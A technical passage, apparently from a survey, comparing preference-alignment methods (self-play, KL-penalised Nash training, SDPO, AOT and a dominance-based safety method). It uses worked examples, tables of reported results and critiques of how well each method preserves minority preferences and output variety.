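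The result applies to games without a penalty. If the payoff is the log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference policy is uniform, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 1 produces the vote shares exactly. Against any opponent, an output's payoff equals its Bradley–Terry score minus a constant, so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation at β = 1, where the match to the vote shares comes from the penalty and self-play has no effect.

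### Results on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they updated throughout training. They used formulas in place of human judges. The first test had three groups of raters whose combined preferences formed a cycle over three options. For a range of group sizes, SPO came very close to the exact mixed equilibrium, while the reward-model policy typically settled on one option.

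The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The preference function compared the robot's final positions on a flat surface. Each position lost to those up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle, so no direction could beat all the others. At a similar angle, positions farther from the centre beat closer ones. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles with a radius of about 10.

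The robot covered every direction over time, but this doesn't mean any one version of the policy did. SPO's theoretical guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but the practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best in validation, which may have only one preferred direction.

On tasks with a clear best behaviour, SPO matched or outperformed the reward model. It also did better on a task where the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of each run. Training with the reward model, which scored individual steps, often failed to produce this behaviour. When the comparisons contained random errors, the reward model did better on some tasks, probably because fitting it averages out noise. These results support self-play for preferences that a simple reward can't express, but only the two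 cyclic tests measured variety.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, explain that the final policy can differ from the average because standard updates circle a mixed equilibrium without settling on it. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and choose among them when generating outputs.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method draws several answers, compares every pair with a preference model, and calculates the equilibrium among them. This can give a mixture of answers from a single model. But if one of the sampled answers beats all the others, the method always returns that one.

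### What a KL penalty preserves

If both players pay a KL penalty with weight τ, the game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

This is the earlier formula for the penalised optimum with the win rate in place of the reward. For two outputs, if a share *p* of people prefers *y*, the difference in win rates is always *p* − 1/2. The equilibrium is therefore

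$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\;e^{(p-1/2)/\tau}.$$

With equal starting probabilities and a penalty of 0.1, the majority's option gets the following share under each method.

| Vote | Fitted reward model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 60% | 52% |
| 60–40 | 98% | 73% |
| 80–20 | 99.9999% | 95% |

Self-play keeps more of the minority's option than a reward model does at the same β, but much of the difference comes from scale. When votes are close, the gap between fitted rewards is about four times the gap between win rates, so a reward model with β = 0.4 gives similar results.

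The methods differ more when people nearly all agree. The gap between fitted rewards can grow without limit as a vote approaches 100%. Win rates are bounded, so the penalty continues to restrain the policy in self-play. As a result, the policy keeps some bad outputs as well as good ones. In the four-route example, penalised self-play at τ = 0.1 still takes a clumsy route about 0.7% of the time and splits the remaining trips 73–27 between D and A.

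### Repeated rounds of training

A penalty protects variety only if the reference policy stays fixed. Developers often train in rounds, drawing new outputs from the latest model and sometimes making that model the new reference. Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the policy's win rate against a set of sampled outputs, minus a KL penalty. They reach similar conclusions for repeated DPO and don't analyse SPO, but its loop works in much the same way.

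Their model has a parameter α for how far the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round's policy becomes the next reference. For D and A, starting from equal probabilities, the ratio settles at

$$\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi(A)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\tau(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

With τ = 0.1, D's share is 73% at α = 0, 88% at α = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at α = 0.9. At α = 1 there is no stable mixture, and D's share approaches 100%.

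Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. These preferences rank the outputs consistently, and if A ranks above B and B above C, the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as the majority preferring A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry model always has this property, and so does the four-route example. If the reference fully follows the policy, all the probability eventually moves to the top output. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to it when updates are strong. Starting with a more varied reference doesn't remove this tendency.

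Cycles create a different problem. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the policy may keep shifting towards whichever answer beats the one it currently produces most often. Suppose each majority is two-thirds, the reference is fixed and uniform, and all comparisons use the policy's own outputs. By the condition Chen and colleagues derive, an even mixture of the three answers is then unstable when the penalty weight is below about 0.096. If the reference fully follows the policy, the mixture is unstable at any weight.

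Chen and colleagues also simulated the process on the HelpSteer tables for 3,000 rounds, updating probabilities over four answers rather than training a language model. Stronger updates and a reference closer to the current policy generally produced more concentrated policies on the transitive tables and larger oscillations on the cyclic ones. The researchers recommend keeping a fixed reference, using smaller updates, and including comparisons of outputs from a fixed source.

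Some methods deliberately move the reference. Wang and colleagues think the penalised equilibrium distorts people's true preferences, so they repeatedly solve the penalised game and use each solution as the next reference, which leads to the equilibrium of the original game. This helps if that equilibrium is mixed. But if D and A are the only options and start at 50% each, the method with τ = 0.1 would raise D's share to 73% after one round and 98% after four.

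### Regularised self-play in language models

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty preserves variety in real language models. They added different penalties to SPPO and trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, using a small preference model to compare its answers. They measured quality by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording among 16 answers to the same prompt. A lower score means more variety.

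| Penalty | Win rate, round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Usual KL | 34.2% | 0.747 | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 35.4% | 0.747 | 0.714 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.745 | 0.739 |

Every penalty improved quality and variety compared with SPPO. Tang and colleagues continued SPPO for up to nine rounds, but the third round gave the best result. They suggest that without a penalty the policy moves towards answers that the preference model judges unreliably. The reference policy can also pull the policy back towards several different kinds of answer.

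The improvement in variety is clear only for wording, because Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether the answers expressed different ideas or would satisfy different people. The comparison also starts after the first round, so it shows how the methods diverged but not how much of the original model's variety they kept.

In a separate synthetic example with several equally good answers, unregularised self-play could settle on just one. Adding a regularisation term that rewards randomness kept several of them. This fits the theory, since the game has many equilibria when answers tie and nothing in the game favours a varied one.

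### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also aims at the equilibrium, but its practical version differs considerably from the theory. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented it on two language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt. GPT-4o added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. The algorithm paired high-rated answers with clearly lower-rated ones, added some pairs from earlier rounds, and trained the model with DPO.

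The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Answers also became longer, from an average of 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, and each configuration had only one training run. Removing GPT-4o's answers, removing the older pairs, or accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Changing the number of sampled answers between one and seven changed it by at most 2.1 points.

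This version loses the main reason for using a preference game. GPT-4o rates each answer with one number, and such ratings can't represent a cycle among the answers to a prompt or a split between groups of users. The current model also becomes the reference in every round, and Chen and colleagues predict collapse in that setting when preferences are strongly transitive. Three rounds may be too few for collapse to occur. The evaluation would be unlikely to detect it, because Tsai and colleagues compared one answer per prompt and set the model to almost always choose the most probable next word.

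## Stochastic dominance as a test of improvement for every ranker

In the four-route example, maximising expected reward and using self-play without a penalty both lead to a policy that always takes the clean direct route D. Ranker 2, who liked the clean detour A best, never gets it. Stochastic dominance is a stricter standard, which a new policy meets only if it is at least as good as the starting policy for every ranker, whatever scores are consistent with that ranker's ordering.

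### Three equivalent definitions

Economists use stochastic dominance to compare gambles when they don't know exactly how much someone values each prize. *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (Levy, 1992) traces early uses to 1932 but dates its wide adoption in economics, finance and statistics to 1969–70.

The basic version is called first-order stochastic dominance. An uncertain reward *X* dominates another, *Y*, if for every threshold *t*

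$$P(X \ge t) \;\ge\; P(Y \ge t).$$

Suppose gamble *X* gives 1, 3 or 5 points with equal probability, and gamble *Y* gives 0, 3 or 4 with equal probability. *X* is at least as likely as *Y* to reach any threshold, so *X* dominates *Y*. A third gamble that always gives 3.5 points has a higher average than *X*, but it doesn't dominate *X* because it never gives 5.

The same idea works when someone has only ranked the options. *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice* (2016) requires that, for every option, the better lottery be at least as likely as the other to produce that option or one ranked above it. Let *C*ₖ(π) be the probability that policy π produces one of a ranker's top *k* outputs. A new policy dominates the old one for that ranker if none of these probabilities has fallen.

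This is equivalent to a statement about expected reward. If *r*₍ₖ₎ is the score of the output in position *k* out of *n*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = r_{(n)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} C_k(\pi)\,\big(r_{(k)} - r_{(k+1)}\big).$$

Every bracket is zero or positive because the scores follow the ranking, so if no *C*ₖ has fallen, expected reward can't have fallen either. Conversely, if some *C*ₖ has fallen, a ranker who scores the top *k* outputs at 1 and the others at 0 is worse off. Dominance therefore means expected reward is at least as high for every reward function consistent with the ranking.

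Equivalently, a new policy dominates an old one if their outputs can be paired one to one so that no new output is worse than its old partner. For example, suppose the starting policy makes 100 trips, 25 by each route, and a new policy makes 100 trips split evenly between D and A. For ranker 2, the 50 new detours can be paired with the 50 old clean trips, and the 50 new direct trips with the 50 old clumsy ones, so that no new trip is worse than its partner. If the robot always takes D, 25 of the new trips must be paired with old detours, which ranker 2 prefers.

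### Testing the earlier policies

Ranker 2 orders the routes A, D, a, d. The table shows how often several policies produce one of this ranker's top routes.

| Policy | A | A or D | A, D or a | Dominates the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | – |
| Always D | 0% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Mean scores, β = 0.1 | 40% | 99.9% | almost 100% | Yes |
| Pooled votes, β = 0.1 | 2% | almost 100% | almost 100% | No |
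| Self-play with a penalty of 0.1 | 27% | 99% | almost 100% | Yes |
| Half D, half A | 50% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

Every other policy in the table also dominates the starting policy for ranker 1. So a penalised reward model or penalised self-play can pass the test, although neither is designed to achieve dominance. Self-play passes narrowly, and a slightly weaker penalty would push A below its starting 25%.

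Always taking D fails the test, even though it raises ranker 2's expected reward from 0.55 to 0.8 with the scores in the example. But ranker 2's ranking would also fit scores of 10 for A, 1 for D, 0.5 for a and 0 for d, and then the expected reward would fall from about 2.9 to 1. Someone who knows the scores can reasonably call the test too strict. It is better suited to cases where only rankings are available.

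### How SDPO builds a target

Farajzadeh and colleagues turn this test into a training method, stochastically dominant preference optimisation (SDPO). They require the new policy to dominate the starting policy under every ranker's ordering. Unlike the max-min rule, this condition uses only the order of outputs, so it doesn't require fitting reward models or putting different people's scores on a common scale.

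The method relies on the proposition that moving probability from output *y* to output *y*′ preserves dominance if every ranker places *y*′ at least as high as *y*. The move can't lower any ranker's expected reward, because *y*′ scores at least as high as *y* under any scores that fit the ranking. The same holds for a series of such moves.

Training uses the proposition as follows:

1. Draw a set of outputs from the starting policy and obtain each ranker's ordering of them.
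2. Put the rankers in a random order. Taking them in turn, give each ranker's best output the probability of the outputs that are worse under all the rankings.
3. Repeat this for other random orders to obtain a target distribution over the set.
4. Train the policy to make each output likely in proportion to its target probability.

In the four-route example, suppose ranker 1, whose favourite is D, goes first. Both rankers place d and a below D, so the probability of those two routes moves to D, which rises from 25% to 75%. A keeps its 25% because ranker 2 places it above D. When ranker 2's turn comes, the clumsy routes have no probability left to transfer. If ranker 2 goes first, A gets 75% and D keeps 25%. Averaging the two orders gives A and D 50% each.

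Probability never moves between D and A. The even split comes from the random order, and dominance doesn't require it. Any policy that drops the clumsy routes and gives D between 25% and 75% of the trips would also dominate the starting policy for both rankers.

For the last step, Farajzadeh and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{y\}\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi^*_{\{y\}}(y_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i)\Big],$$

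where π₀ is the starting policy, {*y*} is a set of *N* outputs drawn from it, π\* is the target for that set and π_θ is the policy in training. They optimise it in the style of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 that raises the log-probability of sampled outputs in proportion to a weight. Here the weight comes from the target.

This resembles supervised fine-tuning on the starting policy's own outputs, with the rankers deciding how much each output counts. A fully flexible policy would match the average of the targets. In the four-route example with sets of eight trips, about one set in 256 contains only clumsy trips. Such a set has no clean route to receive their probability, so about 0.4% of the trips would remain clumsy.

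The guarantee holds even for small sets. Each target dominates the set it came from, and averaging over sets preserves dominance, so the average target dominates the starting policy. But the guarantee applies only to the target, which a limited model may not reach, such as the robot controller that can follow only one central path.

### Improvement under any social welfare function

Farajzadeh and colleagues say that dominance guarantees improvement under any non-decreasing social welfare function. Such a function combines the rankers' expected rewards into one number that never falls when some rankers gain and nobody loses. Examples include a weighted average and the reward of the worst-off ranker. Since dominance means no ranker's expected reward falls, the combined number can't fall either.

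In the four-route example, the even split raises both rankers from 0.55 to 0.9, so the weighted average and the minimum also rise to 0.9. But the claim is only about how the new policy compares with the old one. Always taking D, for example, has a higher weighted average than the even split but a lower minimum. A developer who has settled on a welfare function could do better by maximising it directly. "Improvement" here also includes no change.

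### Disagreement and variety

With a single ranker, SDPO behaves much like ordinary reward maximisation. Probability on any other response can move to ranker 1's favourite, D, so the target policy always produces D. A gets no probability even if ranker 1 considers it 99.9% as good as D, because a ranking doesn't record the size of the difference.

The same happens with a thousand rankers who all put D first. They all agree that D beats A, so the rule permits moving all of A's probability to D. SDPO therefore preserves variety where people favour different good outputs, but it gives no reason to keep several good answers that everyone ranks in the same order. A set of correct proofs that all readers rank by elegance would shrink to the most elegant one. If readers rank two outputs exactly equal, probability may move either way between them.

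Disagreement between rankers can also stop bad outputs from becoming less likely. If we add a third ranker who enjoys the clumsy direct route and orders the routes d, D, A, a, then d can't fall below its starting 25%, because any loss would reduce the new ranker's chance of getting their favourite. Only the clumsy detour a is worse than D and A under all three rankings. Dividing its probability evenly between D and A gives 37.5% D, 37.5% A and 25% d.

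### What the starting policy determines

An unchanged policy satisfies the dominance condition, since every ranker is as well off as before. The condition is therefore a safeguard, and SDPO needs its reassignment step to produce any improvement.

The result also depends on where training starts. Suppose the robot initially takes D 90% of the time, A 2% and each clumsy route 4%. Training can shift only the clumsy routes' combined 8%, so A's final share must lie between 2% and 10%, and its average over the two orders is 6%. If the robot never took A at the start, no sample would contain it, and always taking D would pass the test. This matters for language models such as Olmo 3, whose supervised fine-tuning removed much of the variety before preference training began, because SDPO can protect the remaining modes but can't recover those that never appear.

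Dominance doesn't depend on how many people hold each ranking. Ranker 2's objection to losing detours counts the same whether ranker 2 represents 40% of the users or one user in a million. This helps small minorities, but it also means the result isn't meant to reproduce vote shares.

The random order could make group size matter again. If 60 people with ranker 1's ordering and 40 with ranker 2's all took part separately, someone from the larger group would go first 60% of the time. The target would then be 55% D and 45% A, and the limits would still be 25% and 75%, however large the majority. The target therefore depends on whether developers enter individuals or groups as rankers.

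### More rankers, fewer permitted moves

Each additional ranker can block moves but never permit new ones. Farajzadeh and colleagues illustrate the effect of disagreement with pairs of rankings over eight outputs. In their example of moderate agreement, the two rankers agree on the order of 17 of the 28 pairs of outputs. In their example of low agreement, they agree on only 3. Each ranker's favourite in this second example is the other's last choice, so no probability can move to either favourite. The permitted moves are between outputs lower in the rankings. To use every agreement, a procedure must also consider these moves.

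Careless answers have the same effect as real differences in taste. Suppose 50 people all think a clean route is better than a clumsy one, but each has a 5% chance of ranking the two the wrong way round, which is the error rate if people choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. All 50 would rank the pair correctly only about 8% of the time, so at least one mistake would block the move in the other 92% of cases. Averaging handles such errors well, unlike a rule that requires unanimity. Grouping people with similar tastes and correcting errors within each group would help, but the guarantee would then cover only the groups' estimated rankings and not every individual.

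The method also needs every ranker to order the same outputs, whereas a reward model can learn from comparisons in which different people judge different pairs.

### Improvements that need two moves at once

SDPO's random order resembles what economists call random serial dictatorship. In the version that *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) describes, people take turns in a random order to choose their favourite among the remaining objects. The procedure treats everyone alike but can miss improvements everyone would welcome. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) gives an example in which it selects two options with probability 7/24 each and two others with probability 5/24 each. Choosing between the first two with equal probability is better for everyone, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

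SDPO's proposition has a similar gap. Suppose a policy produces four outputs, P, Q, R and S, with probability 25% each, and four people rank them.

| Ranker | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, R, Q, S |
| 2 | Q, R, P, S |
| 3 | P, S, Q, R |
| 4 | Q, S, P, R |

No two outputs come in the same order on all four lists, so the proposition permits no move of probability from one output to another. For example, ranker 2 objects to moving probability from R to P, and ranker 1 objects to moving it from R to Q. But a policy that produces P half the time and Q half the time dominates the starting policy for all four rankers. The probability of each ranker's favourite rises from 25% to 50%, that of the top two stays at 50%, and that of the top three rises from 75% to 100%. To find this improvement, an algorithm has to move all the probability out of R and S together, so that each ranker's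 gain from one move makes up for the loss from the other.

*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) defines a standard that would rule out such missed opportunities. A lottery is SD-efficient if, comparing lotteries by stochastic dominance, no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. The starting policy with four outputs fails this test but passes SDPO's test, which only requires that nobody loses. This gap doesn't arise with two rankers who never tie outputs, because whenever a dominating policy exists, so does a single move that both rankers accept.

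### Why there is no best policy

Dominance can't order some pairs of policies. For example, always taking D is better for ranker 1 than an even split of D and A, but worse for ranker 2. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectations*, identify this as a main reason why machine learning has made little use of stochastic dominance. It gives only a partial order, so it can't serve as a general definition of the best solution. Training normally works by increasing a single number, which dominance doesn't provide.

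A solution that dominates all others may not exist, so Cen and colleagues look for one that no other solution dominates. They prove that such a solution exists under mild conditions. Their method compares a candidate model with the current one at every threshold in a chosen range, finds the threshold where the candidate's advantage is smallest, and tries to increase the advantage there. The candidate then replaces the current model, and the search stops when no candidate is better by more than a small margin.

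*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several objectives. Its algorithm also compares each candidate with the current policy, and aims for a policy that no available alternative could improve on by more than a chosen amount.

Requiring a policy to be non-dominated isn't enough to protect a minority. In the four-route example, always taking D is non-dominated because any change would hurt ranker 1. Always taking A is also non-dominated, as is every mixture of the two. Requiring improvement over the starting policy as well narrows the choice to mixtures with 25% to 75% D. Non-dominance rules out keeping the starting policy, and the improvement requirement rules out sacrificing either ranker. That still leaves a wide range, so the final choice has to be made some other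 way, such as by the random order.

### AOT and dominance between sets of answers

Other methods use stochastic dominance in preference training but don't test whether each ranker is better off. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). AOT trains a model to make the distribution of rewards for answers people preferred dominate the distribution for answers they rejected. It uses the same implicit reward as DPO, log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)), which is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if less likely.

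An equivalent way to state first-order dominance is that every quantile is at least as high. The lowest tenth of one distribution ends no lower than the lowest tenth of the other, the median is no lower, and so on. AOT estimates these quantiles by sorting. In each batch, it calculates the rewards of *b* preferred and *b* rejected answers, sorts each list from lowest to highest, and compares the lists position by position. If *u*₍ᵢ₎ and *v*₍ᵢ₎ are the *i*-th lowest rewards in the two lists, the loss is

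$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})\big).$$

The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For numbers on a line and a convex cost, pairing the two lists in sorted order minimises the total cost, so a slower search is unnecessary.

Suppose three preferred answers have rewards of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9, and the rejected answers to the same three prompts have rewards of 0.6, 1.1 and −0.3. The preferred answer to the first prompt has a lower reward than the rejected one, so DPO's goal isn't met for that prompt. Sorted from lowest to highest, the preferred rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the rejected rewards are −0.3, 0.6 and 1.1. Each preferred reward is higher than the rejected reward in the same position, so the preferred rewards stochastically dominate the rejected ones.

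Dominance is therefore weaker than getting every comparison right, but it has the practical advantage of not needing paired answers. AOT can learn from a set of good answers and a set of bad answers to different prompts. A second version, for paired data, trains the policy to make the distribution of the margin log(π(preferred) / π(rejected)) dominate the distribution of the same margin under the reference policy.

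Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 60,000 comparisons. They measured quality on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as separate judges. The GPT-4 column shows a single run of each method, and the Llama-3-70B column shows the mean and standard deviation over four runs. KTO and IPO are alternatives to DPO.

| Method | Score from GPT-4 | Score from Llama-3-70B |
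|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 28.8 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.4 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.6 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.5 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.4 |

AOT did best, but in the repeated runs the paired version's lead over IPO was smaller than the variation between runs. On five base models, the better version of AOT beat the best alternative by 2.6 to 6.5 points, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. On other tests, such as school mathematics and commonsense reasoning, the methods scored similarly and AOT didn't always lead. Larger batches improved AOT's AlpacaEval score, as one would expect if they give better estimates of the quantiles.

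None of these tests measured how varied the answers were. Dominance between reward distributions gives no reason to expect variety, because two very different answers with the same reward count as the same. With one reward function and a free choice of policies, dominance even favours collapse. In the four-route example, always taking D earns a pooled score of 0.92 on every trip, which dominates the rewards of every other policy, including the even split.

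AOT can also suppress a minority preference more strongly than DPO does. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between D and A, and people choose D 60% of the time. The preferred list is 60% D and 40% A, and the rejected list is 40% D and 60% A. When unpaired AOT sorts a large batch, it matches D with D in 40% of positions and A with A in another 40%, and these matches have no effect on training. The remaining 20% all match a preferred D with a rejected A, so the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero.

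DPO stops at the KL-penalised optimum for a 60–40 vote because the 40% of people who chose A limit how far it shifts towards D. The paired version of AOT stops at the same point, but with the β of 0.01 that Melnyk and colleagues used, that optimum is already almost 100% D.

### Dominance in safety costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to harm, where comparing whole distributions has a clearer purpose. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and keeps the average harm score, called the cost, below a limit. That average can be low even if a few answers are very harmful. The paper's method, RAD, therefore compares the distribution of costs with that of the reference policy, quantile by quantile.

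Chittepu and colleagues name the partial order as a practical drawback and replace strict dominance with a softer condition. This condition adds up the reductions in cost across all quantiles where the new policy is better and requires the total to reach a minimum, which they set at 10. Quantiles where the new policy is worse don't count against it. If every answer from the reference policy had a cost of 0, a policy with a cost of −12 on 90% of its answers and 50 on the rest would satisfy the condition with a total of 10.8, even though the method is meant to prevent rare harms of this kind. They say that the increases in cost at quantiles where the new policy is worse typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

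In their results, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes worked better than plain dominance. The cost model classed 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for the unweighted version of RAD and 97% for a version that counted only the highest-cost answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, the unweighted version won 38% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 40%. A version with weights that rose steeply towards the highest costs won 28%, lost 20% and tied the rest.

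Treating two equally harmless answers as equivalent makes sense for safety, but a developer who wants to keep several good behaviours needs a comparison that distinguishes between them. SDPO makes this comparison using the differences between rankers' orderings, which a single reward or cost function can't represent.

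## Stochastic dominance tested against reward-model and self-play training

Farajzadeh and colleagues compared SDPO with a reward-based method and with self-play on Point Bot, where two simulated rankers disagree about the best route. Only SDPO raised the average reward of both rankers. Self-play raised their combined reward much more than SDPO did, but it left one of them with a lower reward than before training.

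### The task and the starting policy

The policy steers Point Bot by applying forces along two axes, and some regions of the space are grey. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) described an earlier version of the task and compared the grey regions to grass, which is usually easy to cross but can hide mud or holes. In that version, entering a grey region was worth 5 points on average, but had a 5% chance of losing 500.

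A policy trained mainly for average reward went straight through the grey regions, while one trained mainly for worst-case reward took a longer path that almost entirely avoided them. A policy trained with an intermediate balance between the two partly avoided them.

Farajzadeh and colleagues replaced this uncertainty about one reward function with a disagreement between two rankers. Both like short paths, but only one wants the robot to avoid the grey regions. A partial detour might be neither ranker's favourite. SDPO is meant to keep both driving styles rather than produce a compromise.

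The starting policy came from behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning that copies demonstrators' actions. The demonstrations ran from the bottom left of the space to the top right and reflected both preferences. The learner received only the cloned policy, not the demonstrations.

### The two baselines

The reward-model baseline uses a weighted sum of both rankers' true rewards instead of a learned reward model, and adds an entropy bonus to encourage varied trajectories. Farajzadeh and colleagues call it idealised because a badly fitted reward can't affect training. It also avoids the distortions that come from pooling votes, so it tests what happens when a method maximises the rankers' average true reward.

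The self-play baseline is SPO, which rewards a trip according to how often it beats the policy's other trips. The two rankers judge the comparisons, and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control, updates the cloned policy. Farajzadeh and colleagues used a replay buffer (a store of past experience) of size 1,000. In the original SPO, Swamy and colleagues typically compared each new trip with a queue of 10 to 100 others. If the new comparisons drew on the whole buffer, some of them were with trips from much older versions of the policy.

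### Results

The self-play policy rarely avoids the grey regions, and ranker 1 gains most from this policy, which suggests that ranker 1 is the one indifferent to those regions.

| Measure | Reward model | Self-play (SPO) | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, ranker 1 | +0.843 | +1.800 | +0.620 |
| Reward change, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | +0.438 |
| Change in average welfare | +0.549 | +1.772 | +1.090 |
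| Dominance pairing, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance pairing, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

The first two rows show the change in each ranker's average true reward from the cloned policy, measured in standard deviations of that ranker's rewards under the cloned policy. A change of +1.8 means the average trip is better than before by 1.8 times the typical spread in the old trips' rewards.

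Average welfare applies the same calculation to an equal mixture of the two rankers' rewards. Its unit is the standard deviation of the mixed reward, which is smaller than either ranker's own, so it isn't the average of the first two rows and for SDPO is higher than both. Adding 1.10 times ranker 1's change to 0.93 times ranker 2's reproduces all three welfare figures to within 0.003. Those weights imply a correlation of about −0.5 between the rankers' rewards across the cloned policy's trips, so a trip that one ranker liked tended to displease the other. The correlation is +0.85 in the four-route example, where both rankers dislike clumsy driving, which makes Point Bot a harder test of whether a method can please both.

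Dominance pairing directly tests for stochastic dominance, using its one-to-one definition. The researchers took 100 trips from the new policy and 100 from the cloned one, and counted how many could form pairs in which the ranker prefers the new trip. Complete dominance gives 100%, but even an unchanged policy would score about 92% on average, because two random samples of 100 trips never match exactly. A score near 100% therefore shows that a ranker isn't worse off, but the reward changes are needed to show how much it has gained. For ranker 2, the two baselines scored 36% and 41%, far below what chance could produce, so both clearly fail the test.

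The win rate is the chance that a ranker prefers a random new trip to a random old one, so an unchanged policy would score 50%. With SDPO's win rates of about 70%, the old trip still wins roughly three comparisons in ten, even though the new policy almost completely dominates the old one. This is possible because dominance compares whole distributions and doesn't require every new trip to beat every old one.

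### How the trajectories differ

Farajzadeh and colleagues plotted 50 trips from each trained policy. All three headed for the goal more directly than the cloned policy. The reward-model policy had collapsed to a single mode. The self-play policy still produced both kinds of route, but it seldom avoided the grey regions. The SDPO policy covered both modes and a range of trade-offs between them.

The researchers didn't quantify variety, for example by measuring the share of trips that avoid the grey regions, but the table contains some indirect evidence. The win rate averages the results of all possible pairings, so it can't exceed the score for the best pairing. For the reward-model policy, the two are almost equal under both rankers. The most likely explanation, which fits a policy with one mode, is that nearly every new trip beats the same old trips, so the pairing hardly matters.

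The self-play policy shows the same pattern under ranker 2, with 41.0% and 40.8%, which suggests that its trips very rarely avoided the grey regions. SDPO's figures for ranker 2 are much further apart, at 98.8% and 72.1%, as expected from a policy with a wide range of trips.

The trips between the two modes could be useful compromises or leftovers from the cloned policy. A trip that cuts across the corner of a grey region is slightly too long for ranker 1 and slightly too grey for ranker 2. SDPO doesn't discourage such a trip unless both rankers place it below some other trip in the sample.

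### Weak points in the comparison

The reward-model baseline can't have found the policy with the highest reward. Self-play did better for both rankers, so it would also do better on any weighted sum of their rewards, including the one the baseline was supposed to maximise. This holds whatever weights the researchers chose, which they don't report.

The entropy bonus may be partly responsible, because it trades reward for randomness. But random steering along one route increases entropy without adding a second route, and the baseline still ended up with a single mode. A better-trained version might also have collapsed, as theory predicts, but with a higher welfare score. The 0.549 figure is therefore weak evidence about reward-based training in general.

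Self-play may have favoured ranker 1 partly by chance. If the two rankers count equally, a good short path and a good detour tie when compared. The tie means there is no single equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which ranker self-play will favour. Small random differences in training could decide the result, and a second run might have favoured ranker 2.

Repeated runs would settle this, but Farajzadeh and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor any error bars. Each test uses 100 trips and some of the pairing scores aren't whole numbers, so those scores must be averages over several tests, but the tests could all have used the same trained policies. Swamy and colleagues calculated standard errors over 10 runs when they compared SPO with a reward model, and they used the same learning algorithm and network sizes for both methods. On Point Bot, self-play used soft actor-critic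 while SDPO used a REINFORCE-style algorithm, so some of the difference could come from the algorithms.

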